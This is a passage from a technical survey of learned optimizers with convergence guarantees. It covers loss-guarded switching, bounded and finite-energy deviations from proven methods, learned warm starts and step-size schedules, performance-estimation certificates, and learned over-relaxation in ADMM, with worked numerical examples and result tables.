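These proofs assume that the guard compares the true losses. If it estimates them from a sample, it can accept a learned point that is actually worse than the fallback's. Suppose the true loss of the chosen point is at most 0.01 above that of the gradient step, and the gradient step multiplies the gap by 0.9. Writing Eₖ for the gap to the lowest loss after k steps,

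Eₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.9Eₖ + 0.01

Starting from a gap of 1, this bound falls to 0.41 after 10 steps and 0.105 after 50, but never below 0.1. At a gap of 0.1, the gradient step guarantees an improvement of only 0.01, which a single wrong choice can cancel. The floor equals the error divided by one minus the contraction factor. With a condition number of 100, the factor is 0.99, so the same error gives a floor of 1. A good learned rule may reduce the gap below the floor, but the proof does not guarantee this.

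Averaging over more minibatches lowers the floor, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving the floor takes four times as many. Taking more steps between comparisons also lowers it, because the fallback makes more progress in that time. With 10 steps per comparison and the same error of 0.01, the floor drops from 0.1 to about 0.015.

The stochastic method of Yang and colleagues samples more gradients as the run goes on, which makes the fallback direction more accurate. Their proof still assumes that the comparison uses exact losses.

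### Experiments with a small learned optimizer

Vítků and colleagues' learned optimizer was a small recurrent network with two layers of 20 units, like the one from 2016. They meta-trained it for about 10,000 outer steps, on runs of 100 steps. In each run, it trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They then ran it for much longer on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with five random seeds each. The fallback was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum.

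There were five test settings, one of which used two simple two-dimensional datasets, Circles and Spirals. The other datasets consist of images.

| Dataset and network | Learned optimizer alone | With residual test | With loss guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original network | Fast, diverges after about 1,000 steps | Stable, but slower early on | Fast, then converges steadily |
| Circles, original network | Fast, diverges later | Stable, but slower early on | Fast, diverges after about 20,000 steps |
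| Spirals, original network | Gets past a poor solution where SGD stays stuck | Gets past it more slowly | Better than the learned optimizer and SGD after 50,000 steps |
| MNIST, convolutional network | Diverges quickly | Diverges | Follows SGD |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Diverges quickly | Diverges | Uses SGD from the start |
| 50 classes of TinyImageNet, deeper convolutional network | Diverges to high losses | Breaks down numerically | Almost identical to SGD |

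The loss guard did well in the convolutional tests because it fell back to SGD when the learned optimizer was of no use. It performed about as well as SGD alone but needed more computation. On Spirals, switching between the two optimizers worked better than using either alone.

The failures of the residual test don't contradict the theorem for Safe-L2O, which covers only convex problems. A grid search found no settings that made the test work on MNIST with the convolutional network. One possible reason is that a small gradient doesn't imply a low loss when the loss is nonconvex. For example, x²/(1 + x²) flattens out far from its minimum at 0. If a rule moves x from 1 to 10 and then to 100, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.002 and then to 0.000002, so both moves pass a residual test even though the loss rises from 0.5 to almost 1. A loss guard with a suitable gradient step would reject both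 moves.

Vítků and colleagues attributed the late divergence on Circles to noise in the comparison. The loss was already so low that the variation between groups of 10 minibatches exceeded the difference between the two proposals, so the guard chose the diverging optimizer too often. They later raised both the number of steps per comparison and the number of test minibatches from 10 to 2,000, and the instability disappeared. In two other experiments, 5,000 steps and 2,000 test minibatches had the same effect. This supports their explanation, although they changed both numbers together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But with comparisons this far apart, a learned optimizer that helps for 500 steps and then diverges would lose the comparison after 2,000 steps, along with its early gains.

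The tests were repeated with a second learned optimizer, meta-trained on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. On its own training task, this optimizer did well for many steps before becoming unstable, and the guarded version moved gradually to SGD before the instability began. On MNIST with a convolutional network, the guarded version outperformed both the learned optimizer and SGD for about 100,000 steps and then diverged, with the guard switching rapidly between the two. The residual test kept the same learned optimizer from diverging.

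In these tests, the fallback's learning rate was too large at first, and training diverged whenever the guard switched to it. Vítků and colleagues cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 for two of the experiments. Adam alone also beat the guarded method in the long run in many of the main experiments. Using Adam as the fallback improved the results on Spirals considerably, but the guarantee then requires a convergence proof for Adam.

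The limit of about 1,000 steps for unguarded learned optimizers reflects methods from 2022. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (2025) describes Celo, a learned optimizer that outperformed tuned hand-designed optimizers on a diverse set of tasks outside its training distribution after only 24 GPU hours of meta-training.

### Why the better point need not give the better path

Vítků and colleagues conclude that their method performed at least as well as both of its parts at all times and in all cases. Their results don't fully support this, given the late divergence on Circles and on MNIST with the second optimizer. In another test, the guarded version was slightly slower at first than the second optimizer alone.

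The claim can also fail without any noise, even on a strongly convex function. Take

f(x, y) = ½x² + 0.005y²

with a step size of 0.5. Each gradient step halves x but shrinks y by only 0.5 percent. From (10, 0), a gradient step leads to (5, 0), where the loss is 12.5. Suppose the learned rule proposes (0, 40), where the loss is 8. The guard accepts it, but from there gradient descent can only creep along the flat direction. If no later learned proposal wins, the guarded method has a loss of 7.7 after five steps, while gradient descent alone would have reached 0.05. The guarded method needs about 510 steps to get that low. The theorem still holds, because it promises only that the loss will be below 48.2 after five steps.

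On a nonconvex loss, the disadvantage can be permanent. Suppose the loss is 10 at the current point, and a gradient step would lower it to 9 while moving toward a deep valley whose minimum is 1. The learned rule proposes a point with a loss of 6, but in a separate, shallow valley whose minimum is 5. The guard accepts the proposal because 6 is lower than 9, and both optimizers may then stay in the shallow valley. The guard can also wrongly reject the learned optimizer's steps. If the learned optimizer has to climb for 15 steps to cross a ridge into a better valley, a guard that compares losses after 10 steps sends it back before it gets across.

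Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into the same limit with a different method in *Cautious Optimizers*. They modify each step of a momentum optimizer by dropping the coordinates whose direction conflicts with the current gradient. They prove that, for suitable step sizes, the modified step lowers the loss at least as much as the original step from the same point. They could not extend this result to several steps because the two optimizers reach different regions after the first one, and they note that counterexamples are easy to construct. They still expect the advantage to carry over to deep learning losses, and their experiments on language models and image classification showed a consistent improvement.

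Choosing steps by the immediate change in loss can favor steps that are too short. Ashmitha R and Frochte (2026) explain in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* that earlier researchers found this problem in classical step-size rules used to train neural networks. As the rules chose short steps, training moved into ever more sharply curved regions, which made the next steps shorter still. Ashmitha R and Frochte saw the same pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10.

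A further problem is that rejecting a step doesn't remove its effect on the optimizer's memory. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods for Multiobjective Optimization over Probability Measures* (2026) reports tests of two momentum methods with a guard that forbids any rise in the losses. In one of six settings, the guard increased the first method's iterations from 34 to 89, because the method kept the momentum that had caused the rejected step. Resetting the momentum after a rejection reduced the number to 49. In the other five settings, the guard made no difference to this method. The guard slowed the second method in all six settings, but with resets the guarded version was faster than the unguarded one in five.

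A learned optimizer with a recurrent network has a memory too. The pseudocode for the deterministic version of loss-guarded L2O has no variable for this memory, so it doesn't specify what should happen to it after a learned step is rejected. *AOS* (2026) switches among three hand-designed optimizers during training and converts the running averages stored by one into those of the next. When the learning rates differ greatly, it also phases in the new rate over 400 steps.

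### Later guards

Some later guards need less computation because they don't run two optimizers side by side. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) presents a method that learns a sequence of step sizes, many well above the range that classical proofs allow. If the loss rises by more than a set factor in one step, the method switches to the default step size for the rest of the run. At most one step needs a second update. Because the switch is permanent, it also prevents the rapid alternation Vítků and colleagues observed, but the run loses any later benefit from the learned step sizes.

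Wang, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Continually Adapting Optimizers Improve Meta-Generalization* that when a guard switches to the fallback, it can lead the run to a point where the learned optimizer no longer suits the rest of the problem and becomes useless. Their method, Meta Guard, keeps training the learned optimizer on the problem at hand, and it outperformed the other methods in their experiments. The proof for loss-guarded L2O would allow this retraining because it holds for any sequence of proposals.

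Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026), in *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, give the learned component a much smaller role. A conjugate gradient method adds a multiple of the previous search direction to the negative gradient. The standard formula for this multiple stays in charge, and a small neural network, trained during the run itself, can suggest a different value only when the formula fails or progress stalls. The resulting direction d must satisfy two conditions, with g the current gradient and δ and κ fixed constants:

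⟨g, d⟩ ≤ −δ‖g‖² and ‖d‖ ≤ κ‖g‖

One condition ensures that the search direction points downhill steeply enough, and another limits its length. A line search then looks for a step length that lowers the loss by at least a set fraction of the decrease predicted from the slope, so the method doesn't need to compute a competing fallback step. On 480 standard test problems, the learned component made all six conjugate gradient methods more robust. The number of function and gradient evaluations stayed about the same, but the running times were longer.

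## Limiting how far a learned step may depart from a proven one

A learned rule can keep a convergence guarantee without any test of its steps. Each step adds a learned term, called the deviation, to a proven update, and a limit on the size of the deviation keeps the proof valid. As Häusner and colleagues note, learned methods get their guarantees by restricting what the network may predict.

Such a design never discards a computed step, so each step needs one gradient and one evaluation of the network. The limit also applies during meta-training, so the network learns to work within it.

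### Deviations no longer than a fraction of the gradient

Banert, Rudzusika and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Forward-Backward Optimization using Deep Learning*, start from gradient descent with step size 1/L on a convex L-smooth function. They add a deviation dₖ:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/L)(∇f(xₖ) + dₖ), with ‖dₖ‖ ≤ α‖∇f(xₖ)‖

In this section, α is the limit on the deviation, with 0 ≤ α < 1. The next iterate can be any point in a ball around the point that plain gradient descent would reach. The ball's radius is α times the length of the plain step. Tuning the step size would only move the next iterate along a line.

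For f(x) = x², L is 2 and the gradient at 8 is 16, so the plain step from 8 lands on the minimum at 0. With α = 0.5, the deviation can be as large as 8, and the next iterate lies between −4 and 4.

To see why the loss falls, write g for ∇f(xₖ) and insert the step into the standard upper bound for L-smooth functions, f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖². This gives

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − (1/L)⟨g, g + dₖ⟩ + (1/2L)‖g + dₖ‖² = f(xₖ) − (1/2L)(‖g‖² − ‖dₖ‖²)

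The loss cannot rise as long as the deviation is no longer than the gradient. If the deviation is at most α times the gradient's length, each step lowers the loss by at least (1 − α²)‖g‖²/(2L). Setting α = 0.5 keeps three quarters of plain descent's guaranteed decrease, and α = 0.9 keeps 19 percent. An α above 1 would not rule out a rise in the loss. On x², for example, a step whose deviation is longer than the gradient ends farther from 0 than it started.

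If f is strongly convex, the inequality gives a linear rate, with each step multiplying the gap to the lowest loss by at most 1 − (1 − α²)μ/L. With a condition number of 100 and α = 0.5, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes at most about 610 steps, compared with 460 for plain descent.

Without strong convexity the cost is higher. Banert and colleagues prove by induction that after n steps

f(xₙ) − f⋆ ≤ (L/2)‖x₀ − x⋆‖² × (1 − (1 − α²)/2)(1 − (1 − α²)/3) ⋯ (1 − (1 − α²)/(n + 1))

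With α = 0, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which equals 1/(n + 1). For other values, the logarithm of each factor is roughly −(1 − α²) divided by the factor's denominator. These logarithms add up to about −(1 − α²) ln n, so the product shrinks like n^(−(1 − α²)). Banert and colleagues state the rate as n^(−(1 − α)), which is looser than the rate their theorem gives because it has α in place of the smaller α².

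With α = 0.5, it takes about 535 steps to reach the guarantee that the theorem gives for plain descent after 100. Under the looser rate, it would take about 13,000. With α = 0.9, it takes about 50 billion steps even under the theorem.

Part of this slowdown comes from the way the theorem measures progress. In *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions*, Vernimmen and Glineur (2025) studied gradient descent with errors that obey the same limit. Their bound on the smallest squared gradient so far, relative to the initial gap in the loss, still shrinks like 1/n after n steps. By their formula, matching 100 steps of plain gradient descent takes 200 steps at α = 0.5 and about 1,025 at α = 0.9. The two results are compatible because on a nearly flat function the gradient can be small while the loss is still well above its minimum.

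Vernimmen and Glineur also found that the worst error often points along the gradient, so it has the same effect as a badly chosen step size. It makes the step even shorter when the step size is small and makes it overshoot more when the step size is large. For a range of step sizes in between, the worst error also changes the step's direction. Zhao (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Extremizer for Relatively Inexact Gradient Descent*, proved that Vernimmen and Glineur's one-step bound is exact in this range too.

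### Learned deviations in CT reconstruction

Banert and colleagues build the limit into the network's last operation. If h is the raw output, the deviation is

dₖ = α‖∇f(xₖ)‖ h/√(‖h‖² + 1)

The fraction always has a length below 1, so the deviation stays within the limit for any weights. Meta-training can therefore adjust the weights freely. The network takes the current iterate, the gradient and the previous deviation as inputs.

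Their test problem was computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements taken in many directions. The loss combines the misfit between image and measurements with a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels. Each image had 512 × 512 pixels, and the simulated measurements came from 1,000 source positions with 1,000 detector elements each. According to Banert and colleagues, clinics typically need an image within five minutes, which leaves time for only about ten evaluations of the scanner model. A solver's progress in ten steps therefore matters more here than its asymptotic convergence rate.

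The network was small, with 10,880 parameters. Meta-training used scans from nine patients and took about three days on one graphics card, and the test used 210 images from a tenth patient. When every training run had exactly 10 steps, the loss rose slightly after step 10 before falling again, so Banert and colleagues varied the length of the runs between 10 and 20 steps.

With α = 0.9, the learned rule had a lower loss over the first 10 steps than gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated method, a standard momentum scheme. The same network without the limit did worse over those steps and then quickly diverged. So the limit didn't slow the rule down, even though the worst-case bound for α = 0.9 is far too weak to predict fast progress. Raising α to 0.999 gave the best results in the first 10 steps, but 0.9 came close and converged much faster afterward. Smaller values made the rule behave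 more like gradient descent.

Another test replaced the pixel penalty with one on wavelet coefficients, which favors images that a few coefficients can describe. For this loss, which has kinks where no gradient exists, the method uses two deviations per step and limits their size based on recent movement instead of the gradient. The theorem for this case is weaker. It guarantees that the iterates approach the set of minimizers if they stay bounded, but it gives no rate, and the loss can rise temporarily. In the first 10 steps, the learned rule did much better than ISTA and its accelerated version, FISTA. Of the limits tried, α = 0.5 worked best, and removing the limit made the results worse after step 10.

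### Deviations with finite total energy

A limit set relative to the gradient allows only short steps where the gradient is small, even if the minimum is far away. On the narrow valley f(x, y) = ½x² + 0.005y², the gradient at (0, 40) has length 0.4. With α = 0.9, the longest permitted step from there is 0.76, though the minimum is 40 away.

Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, limit the deviations over the whole run instead of at each step. Their rule is

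xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + vₖ

with a step size η between 0 and 1/L. The squared lengths of the deviations must have a finite sum E, called their energy. In the valley, one deviation of just under 40 units would reach the minimum at once, and its energy would be a little under 1,600.

The loss must be L-smooth and bounded below, but it need not be convex. For this rule, the descent inequality from the previous design becomes

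f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖² + (1/2η)‖vₖ‖²

When these inequalities are added up over all steps, the intermediate losses cancel and leave

‖∇f(x₀)‖² + ‖∇f(x₁)‖² + … ≤ (2/η)(f(x₀) − f_low) + E/η²

where f_low is a lower bound on the loss. The right-hand side is finite, so the gradients go to zero. (The published proof takes a slightly longer route to the same conclusion.)

The iterates may not converge even when the deviations have finite energy, meaning a finite sum of squared lengths. For example, if the loss is flat in some direction, the deviations along it could have lengths 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Their energy is about 1.64, but the lengths have an infinite sum, so the iterate drifts without limit.

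Martin and Furieri also prove a converse, which they call completeness. Take any rule whose updates and gradients both have finite energy. Run it on f, record its iterates zₖ, and set

vₖ = (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ) + η∇f(zₖ)

Gradient descent with these deviations follows the same path, because the gradient terms cancel and leave the recorded update. Both parts of vₖ have finite energy, so vₖ does too. Control theorists use a similar construction to describe all the controllers that stabilize a given system.

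The proof is short because it builds the deviation from a finished run of the target rule. It shows that a suitable deviation exists, but not how to find one without that run. The deviation also depends on f, although the theorem is written as if the starting point alone could determine it. That works for one fixed function but not for a family. For example, moving from 0 to the minimum in one step with η = 0.5 requires a first deviation of 0.5 for ½(x − 1)² and 1.5 for ½(x − 3)².

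The theorem excludes some convergent rules because they converge too slowly. For example, on x², a rule whose iterate after k steps is 1/√k converges to the minimum, but its squared gradients are 4/k, and their sum is infinite.

### Learning length and direction separately

To make sure that the energy is finite, Martin and Furieri split the deviation into a length and a direction:

vₖ = mₖ ωₖ/‖ωₖ‖

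One network produces the length mₖ from the starting point alone, and its structure guarantees finite energy for any weights. An unrestricted network produces ωₖ from the iterates, gradients and losses, but only the direction of ωₖ matters. If the length could respond freely to the gradient, a long deviation might increase the gradient and then lead to an even longer deviation, and nothing would keep the energy finite.

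In their experiment, the learned rule trained a one-layer classifier on MNIST. They meta-trained the rule on 50-step runs with a tanh activation and small initial weights, then tested it with other activations and with initial weights from a wider distribution. Because each gradient came from a batch of 128 images, they used a variant with shrinking step sizes, which has its own convergence proof. For comparison, they meta-trained an unrestricted recurrent network like the one from 2016. The table gives test accuracy after 20 steps.

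| Optimizer | tanh | Sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with guarantee | 87.0% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Learned, unrestricted | 82.2% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Best of four hand-designed | 79.7% | 81.1% | 61.1% |

After 300 steps, six times the length of the training runs, the guaranteed rule was about as accurate as the hand-designed ones. The unrestricted network's updates never shrank to zero and the classifier's weights diverged, whereas no run with the guaranteed rule diverged. However, Martin and Furieri did not get the learned rule to carry over to other datasets, such as Fashion-MNIST, with this simple classifier.

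### Deviations that preserve a linear rate

Finite energy alone does not guarantee a linear rate. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, preserve one by making the deviations shrink exponentially. Suppose the baseline, the proven method to which they add deviations, multiplies the distance to the solutions by at most γ < 1 at every step. If the deviation at step k is no longer than cγᵏ, the distance δₖ satisfies

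δₖ₊₁ ≤ γδₖ + cγᵏ, and therefore δₖ ≤ γᵏ(δ₀ + ck/γ)

The bound keeps the same exponential factor γᵏ but now multiplies it by a factor that grows with k. More generally, c can be a polynomial in k, which makes the growing factor a polynomial of one degree higher.

This factor doesn't change the rate in the limit, but it can considerably increase the number of steps needed. With γ = 0.99, a starting distance of 1 and c = 0.1, the bound rises to about 4.1 near step 90 and falls to 0.01 only after about 910 steps, compared with about 460 without deviations.

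This design has a completeness theorem too, under three conditions:

- The baseline must reduce the distance to the solutions by the factor γ at every step. It must also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that two nearby points stay within a constant multiple of their original distance after one step.
- The target rule must converge linearly at the rate γ, up to a polynomial factor.
- The target rule must be regular, meaning that its updates shrink at this rate as well.

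Regularity excludes rules that reach the solution set but keep moving within it. For example, if every point is a solution, the rule that replaces x with −x always stays at distance zero from the solution set, but it alternates between x and −x forever. The proof again builds the deviations from a recorded run of the target rule.

The conditions on the baseline hold for the proximal point method, projected gradient descent with linear constraints, and gradient descent on a class of smooth functions that includes some nonconvex ones. In the constrained case, the deviation must also keep the iterate within the constraints. The safeguard preserves the baseline's guaranteed rate for the whole class, which can be slow. For the smooth class, γ is √(1 − μ²/L²). Here μ measures how strongly the gradient points away from the nearest minimizer. If L/μ is 100, bringing the iterate a hundred times closer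 to a minimizer takes about 92,000 steps, compared with about 920 under strong convexity.

Nesterov's method converges faster on strongly convex functions, but momentum can temporarily increase the distance to the solution. Its guarantee has the form δₖ ≤ pγᵏδ₀ with p above 1, so deviating at every step could increase the error beyond what the bound allows. Martin and colleagues therefore permit a deviation only once every N steps, with N large enough that pγᴺ < 1. The guaranteed rate then worsens from γ to p^(1/N)γ. For a condition number of 100, γ is about 0.949. If p were 10, N would have to be at least 44, and the guaranteed rate would be 0.971 with a deviation every 100 steps or 0.951 with one every 1,000.

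### Linear systems and predictive control

Martin and colleagues first applied the method to systems of linear equations, Ax = b, by minimizing ‖Ax − b‖². They generated the systems by adding noise to a standard test matrix, for which the minimization problem has a condition number of about 117 million. The baseline was Nesterov's method, whose steps are linear on a quadratic loss like this one. The effects of separate deviations therefore add up, and each fades at the baseline's rate, so deviations at every step are harmless here, although the general theorem doesn't permit them.

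The learned rule, trained on 1,024 systems with runs of 10,000 steps and tested on 256 new ones, made faster progress than the baseline early in the run. It began by moving uphill along the gradient, which raised the loss but built up momentum sooner. A guard that compared losses after every step would have rejected these moves.

When Martin and colleagues removed the exponential limit, poorly chosen updates made the loss so large that training became numerically unstable, and they had to cut the training runs to 30 steps. The resulting rules could diverge when run for longer, even on systems from the same distribution.

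The other experiment was in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, applies the start of the plan and then plans again. The system had two state variables and one control input, limited to between −0.25 and 0.25, and each plan covered 20 time steps. Both the learned method and the baseline, projected gradient descent, came close to the optimal plan after 100 steps, but the learned method had lower costs along the way. It had learned to push the input to its limit promptly when needed.

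The two solvers also controlled the system for 30 time steps. When there was time for only a few optimization steps per plan, the learned solver reduced the total cost significantly. The controller's actions led to states distributed differently from those in training, so this was also a mild test of distribution shift.

### Deviations from a fixed-point iteration

Many methods for constrained problems have no linear rate to preserve. Martin and Belgioioso cover them with the Krasnosel'skii-Mann iteration. For a nonexpansive operator T with a fixed point and a number λ strictly between 0 and 1, their rule is

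xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + λ(T(xₖ) − xₖ) + vₖ

The lengths of the deviations must have a finite sum. The iterates then converge to a solution for the same reason as in the 2023 version of Safe-L2O, where the acceptance test limits the total length of the learned steps. If only the squared lengths had a finite sum, the iterates could drift forever.

Completeness fails in this setting. Martin and Belgioioso give an example in which T sends every point to 0 and the target rule's iterate after k steps is z/k, for some fixed z. The target converges to 0, but reproducing it takes deviations of about λz/k, whose lengths sum to infinity. They also show that under metric sub-regularity, which relates the residual to the distance from the solutions, near a solution the deviations can reproduce every rule that converges linearly and fast enough.

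The test problem was to project points in three-dimensional space onto the intersection of a ball and a plane. The plane was nearly tangent to the ball, and the standard Douglas-Rachford method, which alternates between projections onto the two sets, converged slowly. Trained on 32 points, the network learned to move along the ball's surface. On 1,024 test points, it reached modest accuracy after only a few steps.

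### What "all and only convergent algorithms" does not promise

Martin and Furieri write that their framework covers "all and only" convergent algorithms, but many of these are useless in practice. For example, gradient descent on x² with η = 0.25 halves the iterate at each step. If the deviation 1,000 × 0.5ᵏ is added at step k, the iterates still converge to the minimum at 0, but the early ones can be hundreds of units away from it, even when the starting point is close.

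| Steps taken | Gradient descent | With deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,004 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,002 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 313 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 5.9 |

The first step raises the loss from 64 to about a million, and the iterate needs 12 steps to get closer to the minimum than it was at the start. Yet the deviations have finite energy, about 1.33 million, their lengths add up to 2,000, and they shrink at the baseline's rate. The example therefore satisfies the conditions of all three papers by Martin and coauthors. Only the limit relative to the gradient would exclude it, because it rules out any rise in the loss.

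Replacing 1,000 with a billion would not affect the theorems either. Any finite sequence of deviations followed by zeros meets their conditions, so a rule could visit a million arbitrary points before it started to converge and still have the asymptotic guarantee. This matters when someone uses the iterate before the run has converged, as in a controller with time for only a few steps. On a nonconvex loss, such a detour can also leave the iterate permanently in a shallower valley, just as a loss guard can.

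Completeness doesn't ensure good performance either. The set of convergent rules includes the best ones, but it also includes rules far worse than the baseline. Meta-training searches only the part of this set that a particular network can represent, and it may settle on a mediocre rule.

A designer can limit how far the loss rises by capping the energy E in advance, because the descent inequality implies that the loss never exceeds f(x₀) + E/(2η). With η = 0.25 and a cap of E = 5, the loss never rises more than 10 above its starting value. The inequality also implies that the smallest squared gradient norm among the first K iterates is at most ((2/η)(f(x₀) − f_low) + E/η²)/K.

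The exponentially shrinking designs don't include such a cap, because meta-training also sets the overall scale of the deviations. A cap would be easy to add, but a strict one would also exclude useful steps, such as the jump to the minimum of the narrow valley, which needs an energy of almost 1,600.

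## Learning only the parts of an algorithm that a proof leaves free

A designer can keep a proven algorithm's formula and train only quantities that people usually choose by hand, such as the starting point, the step sizes or a matrix that rescales the gradient, instead of adding a deviation to the algorithm. For some of these quantities, the convergence proof holds whatever values training produces. For others it holds only within a certain range, and the most flexible designs have no complete proof.

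### Learned starting points

*Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms* (Sambharya, Hall and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to predict a starting point, or warm start, from the data that define a problem. A standard solver then runs from that point. The solver converges from any starting point, so it converges whatever the network predicts, even on problems unlike those in training.

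Sambharya and colleagues train the network by running a fixed number of solver steps from its predicted starting point and scoring the point where those steps end. The score is either the fixed-point residual or the distance to a known solution. Scoring the prediction itself by its distance to the solution would be simpler, but two starting points at the same distance can require very different numbers of steps. They illustrate this with the problem of minimizing 5x² + ½y² where neither variable may be negative. Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then replaces negative entries with zero. With a step size of 2/11, the gradient step from (10, 0) leads to (−8.2, 0), which the projection moves to the solution at (0, 0). From (0, 10), each step multiplies y by 9/11, so it takes 23 steps to bring y below 0.1.

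A warm start does not change the solver's convergence rate. For gradient descent on a strongly convex function with a condition number of 100, starting ten times closer to the minimizer removes about 460 steps from the worst-case bound, whatever the final accuracy, and starting ten times farther away adds as many. Sambharya and Stellato computed PAC-Bayes bounds for learned warm starts.

### Learned step sizes

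*Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* divides each run into two phases. In most experiments, the solver used a different trained step size at each of the first 50 steps and a constant step size after that. For gradient descent, the constant must lie between 0 and 2/L, so a sigmoid maps an unrestricted trained parameter into this range. The early steps only determine the starting point of the constant phase, so the convergence proof applies as it does after a learned warm start.

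Many of the trained early step sizes were far above 2/L. Such steps can help on a function like f(x, y) = ½x² + 5y², for which L is 10 and the limit 2/L is 0.2. A step of size 1 from (1, 1) leads to (0, −9) and raises the loss from 5.5 to 405. A step of size 0.1 from there reaches the minimum. The long step removes the error in the flat direction, and the short one removes the error that the long step magnified in the steep direction.

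More generally, if a quadratic function has curvature λ in some direction, K steps of sizes α₀ to α_{K−1} multiply the error in that direction by

(1 − α₀λ)(1 − α₁λ) ⋯ (1 − α_{K−1}λ)

The largest absolute value of this product over all the curvatures bounds the total error after K steps. The bound holds for every quadratic problem with the same curvatures, including problems far from the training distribution.

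Training one step size at a time is easy for gradient descent. If xᵢ is the current iterate on training problem i, xᵢ⋆ its solution and gᵢ its gradient, the step size that minimizes the average squared distance to the solutions is

α = (Σ ⟨gᵢ, xᵢ − xᵢ⋆⟩) / (Σ ‖gᵢ‖²)

But this method chooses each step size without accounting for later steps. In the example above, it gives step sizes of 0.109 and 0.55, which leave the iterate 0.57 from the minimum after two steps. Choosing both sizes together gives 1 and 0.1, which reach the minimum exactly. Training therefore covered ten steps at a time in most of the experiments.

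One experiment used logistic regression, a standard classification method, to separate images of two handwritten digits. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss, averaged over 1,000 test problems, fell below a given level. The learned preconditioner is a network that predicts a separate step size for each coordinate.

| Gap | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method | Learned start | Learned preconditioner | Learned step sizes |
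|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 13 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 780 | 62 | 167 | 640 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 7,738 | 283 | 4,084 | 6,714 | 28 |
| 0.0001 | 54,506 | 1,083 | 32,450 | 34,297 | 40 |

The learned start already met the loosest target, but it still needed 60 percent as many steps as plain gradient descent to reach the strictest one. Its network had 79 million weights and was trained on 10,000 problems. When the network was trained on 10 problems, the learned start saved almost no steps at the strictest target. Ten problems were enough to train the step-size schedule, which had 101 trained numbers because this experiment varied the step size over 100 steps.

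The constant phase is no faster than ordinary gradient descent. A schedule trained only one step at a time did not reach the strictest target within its 100 varied steps and needed 2,330 steps in total. A learned schedule doesn't always beat the best hand-designed method. On ridge regression, a quadratic problem, the conjugate gradient method reached a gap of 0.0001 in 19 steps and the learned schedule in 21. On LASSO problems, the safeguard against a sharp rise in the loss activated in 2 of 1,000 tests.

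### Certifying a whole schedule of steps

A constant final phase gives only an asymptotic guarantee about the run as a whole. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, certify the result after a fixed number of steps K. They train a step size and a momentum value for each step and compute a number γ such that

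f(x_K) − f⋆ ≤ γ‖x₀ − x⋆‖²

for every convex L-smooth function f. For ten steps of plain gradient descent with step size 1/L, γ is L/42, which matches the exact bound given in the first section.

To find γ, they search for the worst function in the class. The algorithm uses f only through its values and gradients at the iterates, so the search can run over finite lists of points, values and gradients rather than over the functions themselves. Known inequalities describe exactly which lists can come from a convex L-smooth function. Written in terms of the inner products between the points and gradients, the search becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. This technique is called performance estimation.

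Sambharya and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when γ exceeds a chosen target:

average loss + λ max(0, γ − γ_target)²

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty does not force γ below the target, so solving one more semidefinite program after training gives the value of γ that can be certified. The certificate covers the schedule as a whole, so individual steps may raise the loss. It also holds under distribution shift within the class. For least-squares problems with a fixed matrix, for example, it covers every measurement vector.

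The size of the semidefinite program does not depend on the number of variables, but it grows with K, so certifying long schedules takes a lot of computation. The bound can also be pessimistic because it covers every function in the class and every direction from the starting point to the solution, while the solver always starts from zero and handles a narrower family of problems. Liu and colleagues argue that algorithms designed by performance estimation are much slower than learned ones on a particular user's problems, because the method restricts the whole path of the iterates. Sambharya and colleagues respond to this trade-off by letting the user choose how strict the target is.

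### Learned over-relaxation in ADMM

The step sizes above follow a schedule fixed before the run. *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees* (Lin, Goulart and Furieri, 2026) instead uses a neural network to adjust a solver during the run. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, minimizes f(x) + g(z) subject to Ax + Bz = c. Each iteration minimizes over x, then over z, and then updates multipliers that penalize violations of the constraint.

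Two settings strongly affect its speed. The penalty parameter is the weight on constraint violations, and the relaxation factor α determines how far each iteration moves. If the penalty is fixed, one iteration can be written in suitable variables y as

yₖ₊₁ = (1 − α)yₖ + αT(yₖ), where T(y) = ½(y + Q(y))

and Q is nonexpansive. Plain ADMM has α = 1, and values above 1 are called over-relaxation. Substituting the formula for T shows that the iteration is an averaged operator with τ = α/2, so the Krasnosel'skii-Mann theorem applies as long as α is below 2. At α = 2, the iteration applies Q itself, which may never converge.

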